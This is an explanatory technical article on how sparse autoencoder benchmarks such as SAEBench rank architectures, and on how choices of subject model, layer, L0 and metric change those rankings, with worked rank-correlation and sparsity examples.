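# How evaluation choices change the ranking of sparse autoencoders

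## What sparse autoencoder benchmarks measure and how they produce a ranking

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network arrives at its outputs. They build on decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, and by mid-2024 researchers were using them on models with billions of parameters (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Benchmarks now compare many SAE designs. The ranking depends on both the SAEs and the decisions of whoever runs the benchmark.

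### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google often used in this literature, the vector has 2,304 entries. These entries are hard to interpret one by one because a single component of a network often responds to several unrelated things. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes this property, called polysemanticity, as the obstacle that early interpretability work faced.

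The usual explanation is superposition. On this view, a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors, with far more concepts than dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, and each entry of the vector reflects many concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) note in *SynthSAEBench* that superposition is efficient for the model but makes its activations hard to interpret. An SAE is meant to recover the underlying directions, on the assumption that only a few concepts are present in any one token.

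In its basic form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) set out in *SAEBench*, an SAE consists of an encoder, a decoder and a training loss:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector of the subject model, the language model under study. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W_E$, adds a bias $b_E$, and applies ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero. The result is a vector $h$ with one entry per latent. Each latent has an activation value, which is its entry in $h$, and a decoder direction, which is its column in the matrix $W_D$. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its activation value, then sums these vectors and a bias $b_D$ to get $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction of $x$.

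The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a coefficient $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent activations. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse, so every SAE involves a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy.

An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Its width is the total number of latents. For instance, an SAE with a width of 65k and an L0 of 40 represents a 2,304-dimensional Gemma-2-2B activation as a sum of about 40 directions out of roughly 65,000.

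Most of the competing architectures change the rule that determines which latents are active, and a few change the loss:

- ReLU SAEs are the basic design above, with the penalty on summed activations keeping them sparse.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest latent activations for each token and set the rest to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so one token can use more latents than another while the average stays at k.
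- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and set any activation below it to zero.
- Gated SAEs split the encoder in two, with one part determining which latents are active and the other how strongly.
- P-anneal SAEs begin training with the ordinary penalty and gradually move to one that is closer to a plain count of active latents.
- Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, train several nested SAEs at once, so that the earliest latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the later ones.
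- Matching Pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time, each time taking the latent that best fits what the previous ones left unexplained.

The Matryoshka design is meant to reduce absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. Bussmann and colleagues found an example when they trained SAEs of increasing width on a small language model trained on children's stories. At a width of 300, one latent fired on female words in general, including "she", "her", "girl", and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". At a width of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a new latent specific to that name fired instead. Absorption lowers the loss because one active latent replaces two, but anyone who reads the general latent as "female words" will be wrong about "Lily". In a Matryoshka SAE, the early latents have to reconstruct the input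 on their own, so a general latent that doesn't fire on "Lily" raises the loss even if a later latent does.

### Why evaluators have to use proxies

If someone had a list of the concepts that Gemma-2-2B really represents, evaluating an SAE would be simple: compare its latents with the list. Nobody has one. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives this as the reason why SAEs are harder to benchmark than most machine-learning systems. Evaluators fall back on proxy metrics, measurable scores that stand in for a quality they cannot observe. (Researchers can build synthetic data with known features and test SAEs on that, but then the question becomes how closely the synthetic data resembles a language model.)

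The obvious proxy is the training objective, which is how well an SAE reconstructs activations at a given sparsity. For some years, researchers judged new architectures mainly by this measure. Karvonen and colleagues show its weakness by imagining an SAE of unlimited width, which could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct activations perfectly with an L0 of 1 but explain nothing. Absorption is a milder version of the same problem, since it improves the objective but damages the latents.

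Researchers improve SAEs by comparing many small changes, such as a different penalty or activation function, and later work builds on whichever variant scored best. Chanin points out that when the proxy is noisy or measures the wrong thing, researchers pursue changes that only look better and miss some real improvements.

### The design of SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and their co-authors created SAEBench in response to the reliance on reconstruction, and Chanin calls it the de facto standard. It combines eight metrics with over 200 SAEs that the team trained to run them on. These SAEs cover seven architectures (all of those listed above except Matching Pursuit), three widths (4k, 16k and 65k) and six target values of L0 (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640). The activations come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, roughly the middle of its 26 layers, and from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a research model less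 than a tenth of its size.

Within each combination of layer and width, the SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order, so differences in score should come from the architecture. L0 is controlled less exactly, because the TopK family can set it directly but designs that rely on a sparsity penalty only get near the target. The measured values extend to about 1,000. The Matryoshka SAEs in the suite select latents with the BatchTopK rule, so plain BatchTopK is the closest comparison for them.

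Karvonen and colleagues also ran the metrics on Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma models with widths up to one million. Those SAEs were trained differently, so they are more useful for studying the effects of width and layer than for comparing architectures.

The suite had to be fast enough for routine use. Running all eight metrics on one SAE of width 16k takes about 110 minutes on a consumer graphics card after set-up, and RAVEL takes 45 of those minutes. Sparse probing and the two metrics that zero out latents for a classifier use stored activations instead of running the language model again, and each takes two to six minutes.

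### The eight metrics

Loss recovered measures reconstruction by its effect on the subject model's next-token predictions. The evaluator replaces an activation with the SAE's reconstruction and compares the model's prediction error with its error when the activation is left unchanged and when it is set to zero. A score of 1 means the replacement did not increase the error, and a score of 0 means it increased the error as much as setting the activation to zero. Mean squared error and explained variance are simpler metrics that compare the reconstruction directly with the original activation.

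Automated interpretability, or autointerp, uses a language model in place of a person to test whether a latent can be described in words. GPT-4o-mini writes a description based on passages that activate the latent, and a judge model then uses the description to predict which of 14 shuffled passages activate the latent. The score is the judge's accuracy over 1,000 latents drawn from the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had trouble distinguishing architectures this way.

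Sparse probing tests whether a concept that people have labelled in advance is concentrated in a few latents. For each concept, the evaluator picks the k latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, trains a probe (a simple classifier) on those latents alone, and measures its accuracy on new examples. The 35 yes-or-no tasks come from five datasets and include identifying a person's profession, the language of a text or the topic of a news article. The main results use a single latent. A later addition to SAEBench, sae-probes, runs the same kind of test on 113 datasets and tunes the probe with cross-validation.

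The absorption metric uses the first letters of words to detect gaps like the one at "Lily". The evaluator uses a probe on the subject model's activations to get a reference direction for a feature such as "starts with S", then finds the latents that mainly track that letter. On tokens where those latents don't fully represent the letter, the metric measures how much of its representation other latents carry. SAEBench inverts the result in its plots, so a higher score there means less absorption.

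Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on deliberately biased data. For example, the data might contain only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier can tell the professions apart by gender. The evaluator then zeroes the N latents most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is the share of the accuracy lost to the bias that zeroing these latents restores.

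Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes and needs no biased data. The evaluator trains one probe per class, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, then zeroes the N latents most important to one probe. The score is high if that probe loses accuracy and the others do not. For both SCR and TPP, Karvonen and colleagues base their main results on N = 20, which they consider a practical number for a person to inspect.

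RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests how changing an SAE's latents affects the subject model's answers. The evaluator copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan (the cause score) while still giving French as the city's language (the isolation score). The disentanglement score is the average of the two. For one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin measured a cause score of 0.676 and an isolation score of 0.736, which give a disentanglement score of 0.706. A supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues include as a ceiling reaches 0.87.

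The unlearning metric tests whether an SAE can help remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The evaluator finds latents that fire often on biology texts and rarely on general ones, sets them to negative values whenever they fire, and measures how far the model's accuracy falls on questions about hazardous biology. Only settings that keep accuracy on unrelated subjects such as history and geography above 99% count. The metric uses only one of the existing question sets because Gemma-2-2B had too little knowledge to be worth testing on the others.

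These scores measure different properties. An SAE with easily described latents could still spread the concept of gender over hundreds of them, and it would then score well on autointerp and badly on SCR. The supervised metrics also cover only concepts that have labelled data, which are a small part of what an SAE with 65k latents can represent.

### The headline ranking

SAEBench ranks SAE architectures one metric at a time. The evaluator plots each SAE's score against its L0, joins the SAEs of one architecture into a curve, and checks which curve is highest over the L0 range of interest. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the eight metrics into a single number because they consider any weighting arbitrary, so the overall ranking depends on how many metrics each architecture wins.

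On Gemma-2-2B, at a width of 65k and L0 values of roughly 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs rank first because they lead on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. However, they reconstruct worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. ReLU SAEs rank last. They have the lowest loss recovered and score worse than every other architecture on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, though they perform comparably on unlearning.

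Matryoshka SAEs win on five metrics, but not equally convincingly. They lead by 30 to 40% on SCR and absorption, while all architectures score within a narrow band on sparse probing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) first announced *SAEBench* in a blog post, and their March 2025 update to that post makes a slightly weaker claim than the paper, that Matryoshka SAEs are best on four metrics and "near best" on sparse probing. It also reports that TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal SAEs are often difficult to tell apart on these metrics. The ranking therefore has a clear top and a fairly clear bottom, but the order of the five architectures in between means much less.

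The Matryoshka lead also depends on width, and can shrink or disappear in smaller SAEs. As SAEs grow from 4k to 65k latents, most architectures get worse on absorption and on SCR at a fixed number of zeroed latents, while Matryoshka SAEs get only slightly worse on absorption and generally improve on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs split general concepts into narrower ones as they get wider, and that nested training prevents this.

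Bussmann and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in the paper that presented the Matryoshka results. Matryoshka autoencoders did better on sparse probing and concept erasure and showed less absorption, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. This confirmation is weaker than it seems because the two papers share two authors, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, and both papers rely on Gemma-2-2B for their main benchmark results.

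This ranking has a different winner from one based on loss recovered, the older metric. At an L0 below 100, ranking by loss recovered alone would put BatchTopK first and Matryoshka fifth of seven.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

To say how much a ranking changes when the evaluator does something differently, one needs a number for the agreement between two orderings. Two rank correlations are in common use, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ. Both run from −1 for a reversed order to +1 for an identical one, and unrelated orders average 0. For $n$ items without ties, *Some Notes on the Similarity of Priority Vectors* (2022) gives them as

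$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. For τ, one goes through all pairs of items and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order ($n_c$, the concordant pairs) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders ($n_d$, the discordant pairs).

A reconstruction metric might rank four SAEs of the same width and L0 in the order BatchTopK, TopK, Matryoshka, ReLU, while a disentanglement metric might rank them Matryoshka, BatchTopK, TopK, ReLU. These orders are made up, but they follow the SAEBench pattern.

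| SAE | Rank on reconstruction | Rank on disentanglement | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| TopK | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Matryoshka | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| ReLU | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 6)/(4 × 15) = 0.4. The four SAEs form six pairs. The two metrics disagree on two of them, Matryoshka against BatchTopK and Matryoshka against TopK, and agree on the other four, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. The two coefficients weigh the same disagreement differently, so a ρ from one study is not directly comparable with a τ from another.

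Both coefficients are positive even though the metrics rank different SAEs first, because three of the four SAEs keep their relative order and the coefficients give first place no special weight. A practitioner who only wants to choose an SAE may therefore care more about which one ranks first than about ρ.

Rank correlations computed on only a few items also call for caution. Four items have only 24 possible orders, and 9 of them have a ρ of 0.4 or more with any given ranking, so agreement at this level would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Rank correlations also ignore the size of the gaps. A lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.3, so noise alone can swap two nearly equal SAEs.

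Before computing a benchmark score, the evaluator chooses which subject model and layer to use, at what sparsity to compare the designs, how much to tune each method and baseline, which concepts to test, how many latents a metric may read or set to zero, how to normalise and combine the scores, and how many random seeds to run. The evaluator also chooses the metrics, and how much that choice matters depends on how closely the metrics agree with one another and with ground truth where that exists.

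## The language model and the layer

The SAEBench ranking is based mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Anyone who uses it to choose an SAE for another model or layer has to assume that it still holds there, but using a different model or a different layer could change the ranking. Scores from different models may also not be comparable, though the same architecture could still score highest on each.

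Later work has often used the same layer. *CE-Bench* (2025), another interpretability benchmark, compares 36 SAEs of six architectures, all 65k wide and trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It finds TopK and P-anneal the most interpretable, which closely agrees with SAEBench, but it doesn't include Matryoshka. For the 2026 audit, Chanin also trained both sets of language-model SAEs on that layer, and used other model families only to check how much scores vary between random seeds.

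### Whether a lead holds on another model

The most direct evidence comes from SAEBench, where Karvonen and colleagues found the same reconstruction trends on Pythia-160M as on Gemma-2-2B, but substantially different patterns on the metrics that rely on labelled concepts (SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption). The Matryoshka advantage on SCR, one of the largest gaps in the Gemma results, does not appear on Pythia. The paper plots the Pythia scores but gives no rank correlation between the two models, so it is hard to say how much the full ranking changes.

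Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the two models' capabilities. Their supervised metrics depend on the subject model having robust representations of spelling, professions and demographics, which are probably weaker in a small model. If Pythia's activations represent gender only faintly, no SAE can isolate it well, and a better architecture is unlikely to score much higher than a worse one. They therefore base their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B, which they also consider closer to real-world use.

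This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the two models differ in much more than size:

- They come from different families, with different training data and different tokenizers.
- The SAEs for both models were trained on the Pile, a text collection that is Pythia's own training corpus but not Gemma's.
- Layer 8 of Pythia's 12 layers is relatively deeper than layer 12 of Gemma's 26.
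- An SAE with 65k latents has about 85 times as many latents as Pythia's activation vector has entries, against 28 times for Gemma.

The last difference should, if anything, favour Matryoshka on Pythia, assuming that its advantage comes from resisting the splitting of concepts in wide SAEs.

The absorption results also fit the explanation imperfectly. That metric only counts tokens whose first letter a probe on the model's activations identifies correctly, so it already discards the clearest cases of a missing concept. Its pattern still changed between the models. (A probe can succeed on a weakly represented letter, so this doesn't refute the explanation.)

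A better test would measure how accurately ordinary probes detect each concept in the raw activations of both models. If weak representation is the cause, the Matryoshka lead on SCR should return on Pythia for concepts that probes detect as accurately there as in Gemma, and it should shrink on Gemma for concepts that probes detect poorly. Another option is to train the same architectures on several sizes of Pythia at matched depths, which would keep the model family and training data fixed.

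Results on other models suggest that factors besides model size also matter. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, using five architectures and six sparsity levels at a width of 16k. Loss recovered is high on all three models. SCR improves most clearly on Gemma-2-9B, the largest, which is consistent with the size explanation. However, Qwen-2.5-3B is slightly larger than Gemma-2-2B, yet its SCR and RAVEL results are more fragile at high L0, and its absorption worsens more as L0 grows.

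The leading architectures also differ somewhat by model. On autointerp, Wang and colleagues single out TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU on Gemma-2-2B, but TopK and JumpReLU on Qwen. These architecture comparisons describe plotted curves and are not statistical tests. The agreement between interpretability and usefulness for steering also varies by model. The study includes no Matryoshka SAEs, so it doesn't test the main SAEBench result.

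Moving an architecture to a new model can also change its ranking because the old training settings no longer work. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, trained 162 SAEs on GPT-2 Small, OPT-125M and a one-layer model trained on children's stories, starting from SAEBench's settings for Pythia and Gemma. The TopK designs kept to their target L0, but Gated and JumpReLU SAEs trained with the same penalty had very different sparsity on different models. Zhang and Wang say that tuning the settings for each model could sharpen some of their architecture results and possibly reverse others.

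On the language model, they found that the latents contributing most to an SAE's total activation were significantly harder to interpret than the rest for five of seven architectures, but not for Gated or JumpReLU. Yet on synthetic data, where they controlled sparsity during training, JumpReLU showed the strongest effect. Someone who looked only at the language-model results might have credited JumpReLU's architecture with an advantage that came from its L0.

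*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this difficulty by rescaling activations to a common average size, so that training settings transfer better between layers, and by using a penalty that pulls each SAE towards a chosen L0. The release covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with a fuller range of widths at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model.

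The release nearly covers the range of model sizes missing from the Pythia comparison. However, its SAEs all combine JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, so there is no other architecture to rank them against. Training plain JumpReLU SAEs at the same depths and L0 values would show whether the benefit of Matryoshka training grows with model size.

### Whether a lead holds at another layer

There is even less evidence about layers. SAEBench covers seven architectures but only one layer per model. Zhang and Wang also drew on an earlier set of 108 TopK and ReLU SAEs at layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, and on a set of ReLU SAEs covering all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. Neither set includes Matryoshka SAEs, so none of this data can show whether their lead at layer 12 would hold at layer 5 or layer 19.

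Researchers do have evidence on how the metrics themselves behave across layers. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope SAEs with widths from 16k to one million at layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Three of their results are relevant to ranking SAEs.

Unlearning works best at earlier layers. It scores near zero at layers 19 and 31, which are only about three-quarters of the way through their models, whatever the SAE width. If all architectures scored near zero there, their ranking would carry almost no information, and an evaluator who tested only layer 19 might wrongly conclude that the choice of SAE doesn't matter for unlearning.

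Sparse probing scores increase at later layers. A mediocre SAE at layer 19 could therefore outscore a good one at layer 5, only because the model's activations at layer 19 make the tested concepts easier to find. Comparisons between architectures need to use the same layer.

Third, the effects of width are fairly stable. In both models, wider SAEs do better on loss recovered and autointerp and worse on absorption, SCR and TPP. SAEBench found broadly the same pattern for most non-Matryoshka architectures, so results from two model sizes and more than one training set-up support it. However, both models are from the Gemma 2 family, and Gemma Scope uses only JumpReLU SAEs.

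The choice of layer can also make a metric invalid. The original absorption metric, from 2024, tested latents suspected of absorbing a letter by setting each one to zero at the token being spelled and measuring how the model's answer on a spelling task changed. This works in early and middle layers. By the later layers, the model has moved the spelling information to the final token of the prompt, where it produces the answer. Zeroing a latent at the original token then has no effect, even if the latent has absorbed the letter completely. The metric would therefore have reported less absorption at late layers for a reason unrelated to the SAE.

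Karvonen and colleagues replaced the check on the model's answers with a measurement made inside the activation itself. With $p$ as the probe's direction for a letter, the new metric compares the main latents' contribution along $p$ with that of other latents. Where the main latents fall short of the model's own activation along $p$ and other latents make up some of the difference, the score for the token is

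$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i \, (d_i \cdot p)}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i \, (d_i \cdot p) + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i \, (d_i \cdot p)}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation value of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. "Other" covers the remaining latents that point at least partly along $p$. If the main latents contribute 1 unit along $p$ and the others contribute 3, the absorption score is 0.75. Tokens that don't meet the conditions score 0, and the final result is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

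The new version works at any layer but, unlike the old one, doesn't show that the absorbing latents matter to the model's behaviour. It shows only that they point in the right direction. The same movement of information between tokens might also help explain why unlearning fails at late layers, since changing a latent there may come too late to affect the answer. Karvonen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

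### Whether scores from different models are comparable

Several SAEBench metrics adapt their test material to the subject model. This makes sense for comparing SAEs on one model, because there is no point in testing an SAE on facts the model hasn't learned. But it means the same metric can test two models on different material.

| Metric | How the test depends on the subject model |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Needs a model that predicts text well enough for a loss of accuracy to mean something |
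| Absorption | Takes its words from the model's own vocabulary and counts only those whose first letter a probe gets right |
| RAVEL | Keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model's predictions are most accurate |
| Unlearning | Keeps only questions that the model answers correctly in every ordering of the options |
| SCR and TPP | Measure changes in the accuracy of probes trained on the model's activations |

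RAVEL's entities and templates for Gemma-2-2B may not suit another model, so an evaluator has to select them again. SAE Bench's documentation, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, lists Pythia and Gemma as the main models that work without changes to the software. Other models need new settings for batch size and number format and, for RAVEL, a setting that identifies part of the network. Chanin notes that unlearning requires a chat model, while the other metrics use base models.

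In the extreme case, Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs trained on a finished model with SAEs trained on the same model at initialisation, when its weights were still random. Both sets were TopK SAEs of width 16k, trained on layer 10 of Pythia-1B using 100 million tokens. If a metric detects learned structure, SAEs on the finished model should score higher.

The SAEs on the finished model scored higher than those on the random model on most metrics. The gap was large on sparse probing and SCR, where the SAEs on the random model did about as well as, or worse than, probes on the raw activations. On autointerp, the SAEs on the finished model did only slightly better, and on TPP they scored lower.

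Karvonen and colleagues warn against treating the TPP result as proof that the metric is bad. TPP depends on changes in probe accuracy, and probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy, so a ten-point drop is not equivalent in the two models. On the sparse probing tasks, for instance, probes on the raw activations reach 94% accuracy with the trained model and 84% with the random one.

The lower starting point makes the two scores hard to compare, but it doesn't fully explain why the random model's score is *higher*. Suppose zeroing the latents removes half of a probe's accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. A probe at 94% would lose 22 points and a probe at 84% would lose 17, so the random model would get the lower TPP score. For the lower starting point to explain the result, the weaker probes must also lose a larger share of their above-chance accuracy, perhaps because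 more of their correct decisions are near the decision boundary, where a small change can reverse them.

Alternatively, the random model's latents may respond to individual words, so that zeroing a few latents removes most of the information a probe uses to identify dentists without affecting the probe for architects. Reporting each loss as a share of the probe's accuracy above chance would correct for the different starting accuracies, but it would not distinguish between these two explanations.

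The idea about individual words has some support. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a broader version of the experiment on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its original initialisation and with two versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of a similar scale. One of these two versions kept the trained token embeddings (the input vectors that represent tokens). As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding.

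In many settings, SAEs on the random models matched those on the trained models in autointerp and in reconstruction measures such as explained variance. The control scored near chance on autointerp, so the higher scores reflected some structure, but much of it came from regularities in the text that a random network preserves. The gap between trained and random models was wider for Pythia-70M than for the larger models, so how well autointerp distinguishes the two depends on the model.

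The two studies agree more than their main findings suggest, since Karvonen and colleagues also found only a slight difference on autointerp. In SAEBench's autointerp test, the judge picks out passages that activate a latent, whereas Heap and colleagues mainly asked a judge whether the right tokens in a passage had been highlighted. The clear gaps in SAEBench were on sparse probing and SCR, which Heap and colleagues did not report. Neither experiment ranks architectures, because both mainly used TopK SAEs.

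Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread across tokens. On random models, latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every layer. On trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. A latent that fires only on the word "dentist" is easy to describe and can get an excellent autointerp score. Ranking SAEs by autointerp at a late layer may therefore favor the ones that miss that layer's more abstract concepts.

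## Comparing architectures at equal sparsity

Even when two SAEs come from the same layer of the same model, one can outscore the other only because it uses more latents per token. Most SAEBench metrics change with L0, and they don't all change in the same direction. Karvonen and colleagues found these tendencies across their suite:

| Metric | L0 at which SAEs tend to score best |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | High |
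| Absorption | High |
| RAVEL and TPP | High, often above 400 (most clearly for TPP) |
| Sparse probing and SCR | Moderate |
| Autointerp | Low |

A new architecture at an L0 of 100 will probably score better on loss recovered than an old one at an L0 of 50, and may well score worse on autointerp, even if the two designs are equally good. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise anyone who proposes a new design to train several SAEs with L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines.

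### Getting two designs to the same L0

Penalty-based SAEs only get near a target L0, so matching them to a TopK SAE takes some trial and error. Wang and colleagues targeted six L0 values from 50 to 820. For TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, they set k to each value. To span a similar L0 range, they tried six penalties from 0.012 to 0.060 for ReLU SAEs and six from 0.012 to 0.080 for Gated SAEs.

L0 doesn't change evenly with the sparsity penalty. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on synthetic data with 11 features active on average, and a wide range of penalties produced an L0 close to 11. They count this in favour of the training method, since training reaches the correct L0 without precise tuning of the penalty, but the same behaviour makes other L0 values harder to reach.

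Adjusting the sparsity penalty automatically during training can bring an SAE to the target L0. *SynthSAEBench* does this after every batch, raising the penalty if a running average of L0 is above the target and lowering it if the average is below. Once L0 is moving towards the target, the adjustments are cut to a hundredth of their size to avoid overshooting. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) fine-tunes existing SAEs into a new design and penalizes deviation from a target based on the original SAE's L0. The resulting SAEs use at most 1% more latents than the originals, so extra latents can explain very little of any improvement.

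### One L0, a whole curve or an average

With SAEs at several L0 values, an evaluator can compare two designs at a single L0, compare their whole curves of score against L0, or average each design's scores over a range. These methods agree when one curve is higher everywhere, but they can pick different winners when the curves cross. Here are made-up scores for two designs, where higher is better:

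| L0 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | Average of first three | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.347 | 0.310 |
| Design B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.317 | 0.315 |

A does better at 40 and 80, and B does better at 160 and 320. A also has the better average up to 160, but including the SAEs at 320 puts B slightly ahead. An evaluator could reasonably choose either range.

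An average over a range of L0 values can also change when an SAE misses its target L0. Suppose that A relies on a sparsity penalty, and that the SAE meant to have an L0 of 160 ends up at 210. An average over L0 values from 40 to 200 would leave that SAE out, and A's average would rise from 0.347 to 0.380 only because of the missed target. SAEBench averages over this same range to summarize how scores change with width. Karvonen and colleagues warn that this summary is mainly for studying width, because the architectures' L0 values are distributed differently.

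Plotting whole curves shows where the designs' curves cross, at an L0 of about 110 in this example. Researchers often describe progress on such plots using the Pareto frontier. An SAE is on the frontier if no other SAE is at least as good on both sparsity and score and better on one. For reconstruction, the frontier is usually a long curve, because using more latents improves the score.

In the example, however, the Pareto frontier contains only one SAE, A at an L0 of 40, which has both the lowest L0 and the highest score in the table. B's lead at 160 matters only to someone who needs an L0 of 160 for another reason, such as better reconstruction. On a metric that gets worse as L0 rises, a design can therefore advance the frontier and still be the worse choice over most of the L0 range.

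### How the SAEBench ranking changes with L0

The SAEBench ranking also changes with L0. Karvonen and colleagues compared loss recovered for SAEs with 65k latents on Gemma-2-2B and found clear gaps between the architectures at L0 values below 100. BatchTopK did best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most perform about equally, and only P-anneal and ReLU still do worse. An architecture that reconstructs better at an L0 of 50 may therefore have no advantage at 300.

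Matryoshka SAEs lead on other metrics at L0 values between 40 and 200, but that lead often disappears at higher L0. ReLU SAEs rank last overall, but with 65k latents and an L0 above 200 they get the best scores of any architecture on single-latent sparse probing. Scores on that metric are close together, so this is weak evidence in favour of ReLU, but an evaluator who stopped at an L0 of 200 would have missed it.

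Karvonen and colleagues mention 20 to 200 as the usual range because earlier work found the most interpretable latents there, and they suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise between the metrics. The narrower range is sensible for someone who wants one SAE for many purposes. It is less suitable for ranking architectures, because it lies entirely within the range where Matryoshka does best and excludes the values above 400 where SAEs do best on TPP and RAVEL.

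The high L0 values on TPP and RAVEL surprised Karvonen and colleagues. They suspect that a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in each active latent, which makes the concepts harder to separate. SCR is closely related to TPP but doesn't show the same pattern, so the explanation is incomplete at best. If it is even partly right, though, a low L0 changes what the latents represent.

### Whether a low L0 produces the wrong features

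In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that an SAE with too low an L0 learns the wrong features, and that it reconstructs better by doing so. They therefore argue against treating all sufficiently low L0 values as equally good, as comparisons at matched L0 do.

Their smallest experiment uses synthetic activations with five features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature tends to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. They then started another SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first feature. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the component was negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a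 "Harry Potter" feature, since the two rarely occur together.

This happens because a latent that mixes two features can partly make up for a latent that the SAE isn't allowed to use. Suppose there are two features of equal strength, and the SAE may use only one latent per input. Feature 1 occurs alone 40% of the time, both features occur together 40% of the time, and otherwise neither occurs. One latent points along feature 2. The other points either exactly along feature 1 or along a mixture of 0.6 parts feature 1 and 0.4 parts feature 2. The squared errors are:

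| Input | Probability | Error with the pure latent | Error with the mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 0.4 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Both features | 0.4 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Neither feature | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The mixed latent does worse when feature 1 occurs alone, but so much better when both occur that training will prefer it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general result for a simplified TopK SAE without bias terms. Suppose the SAE has learned every feature correctly, and let $A$ be the event that latent $i$ is active while feature $j$ is present but its own latent has to stay off. Tilting latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes the expected error $\mathcal{L}$ at the rate

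$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

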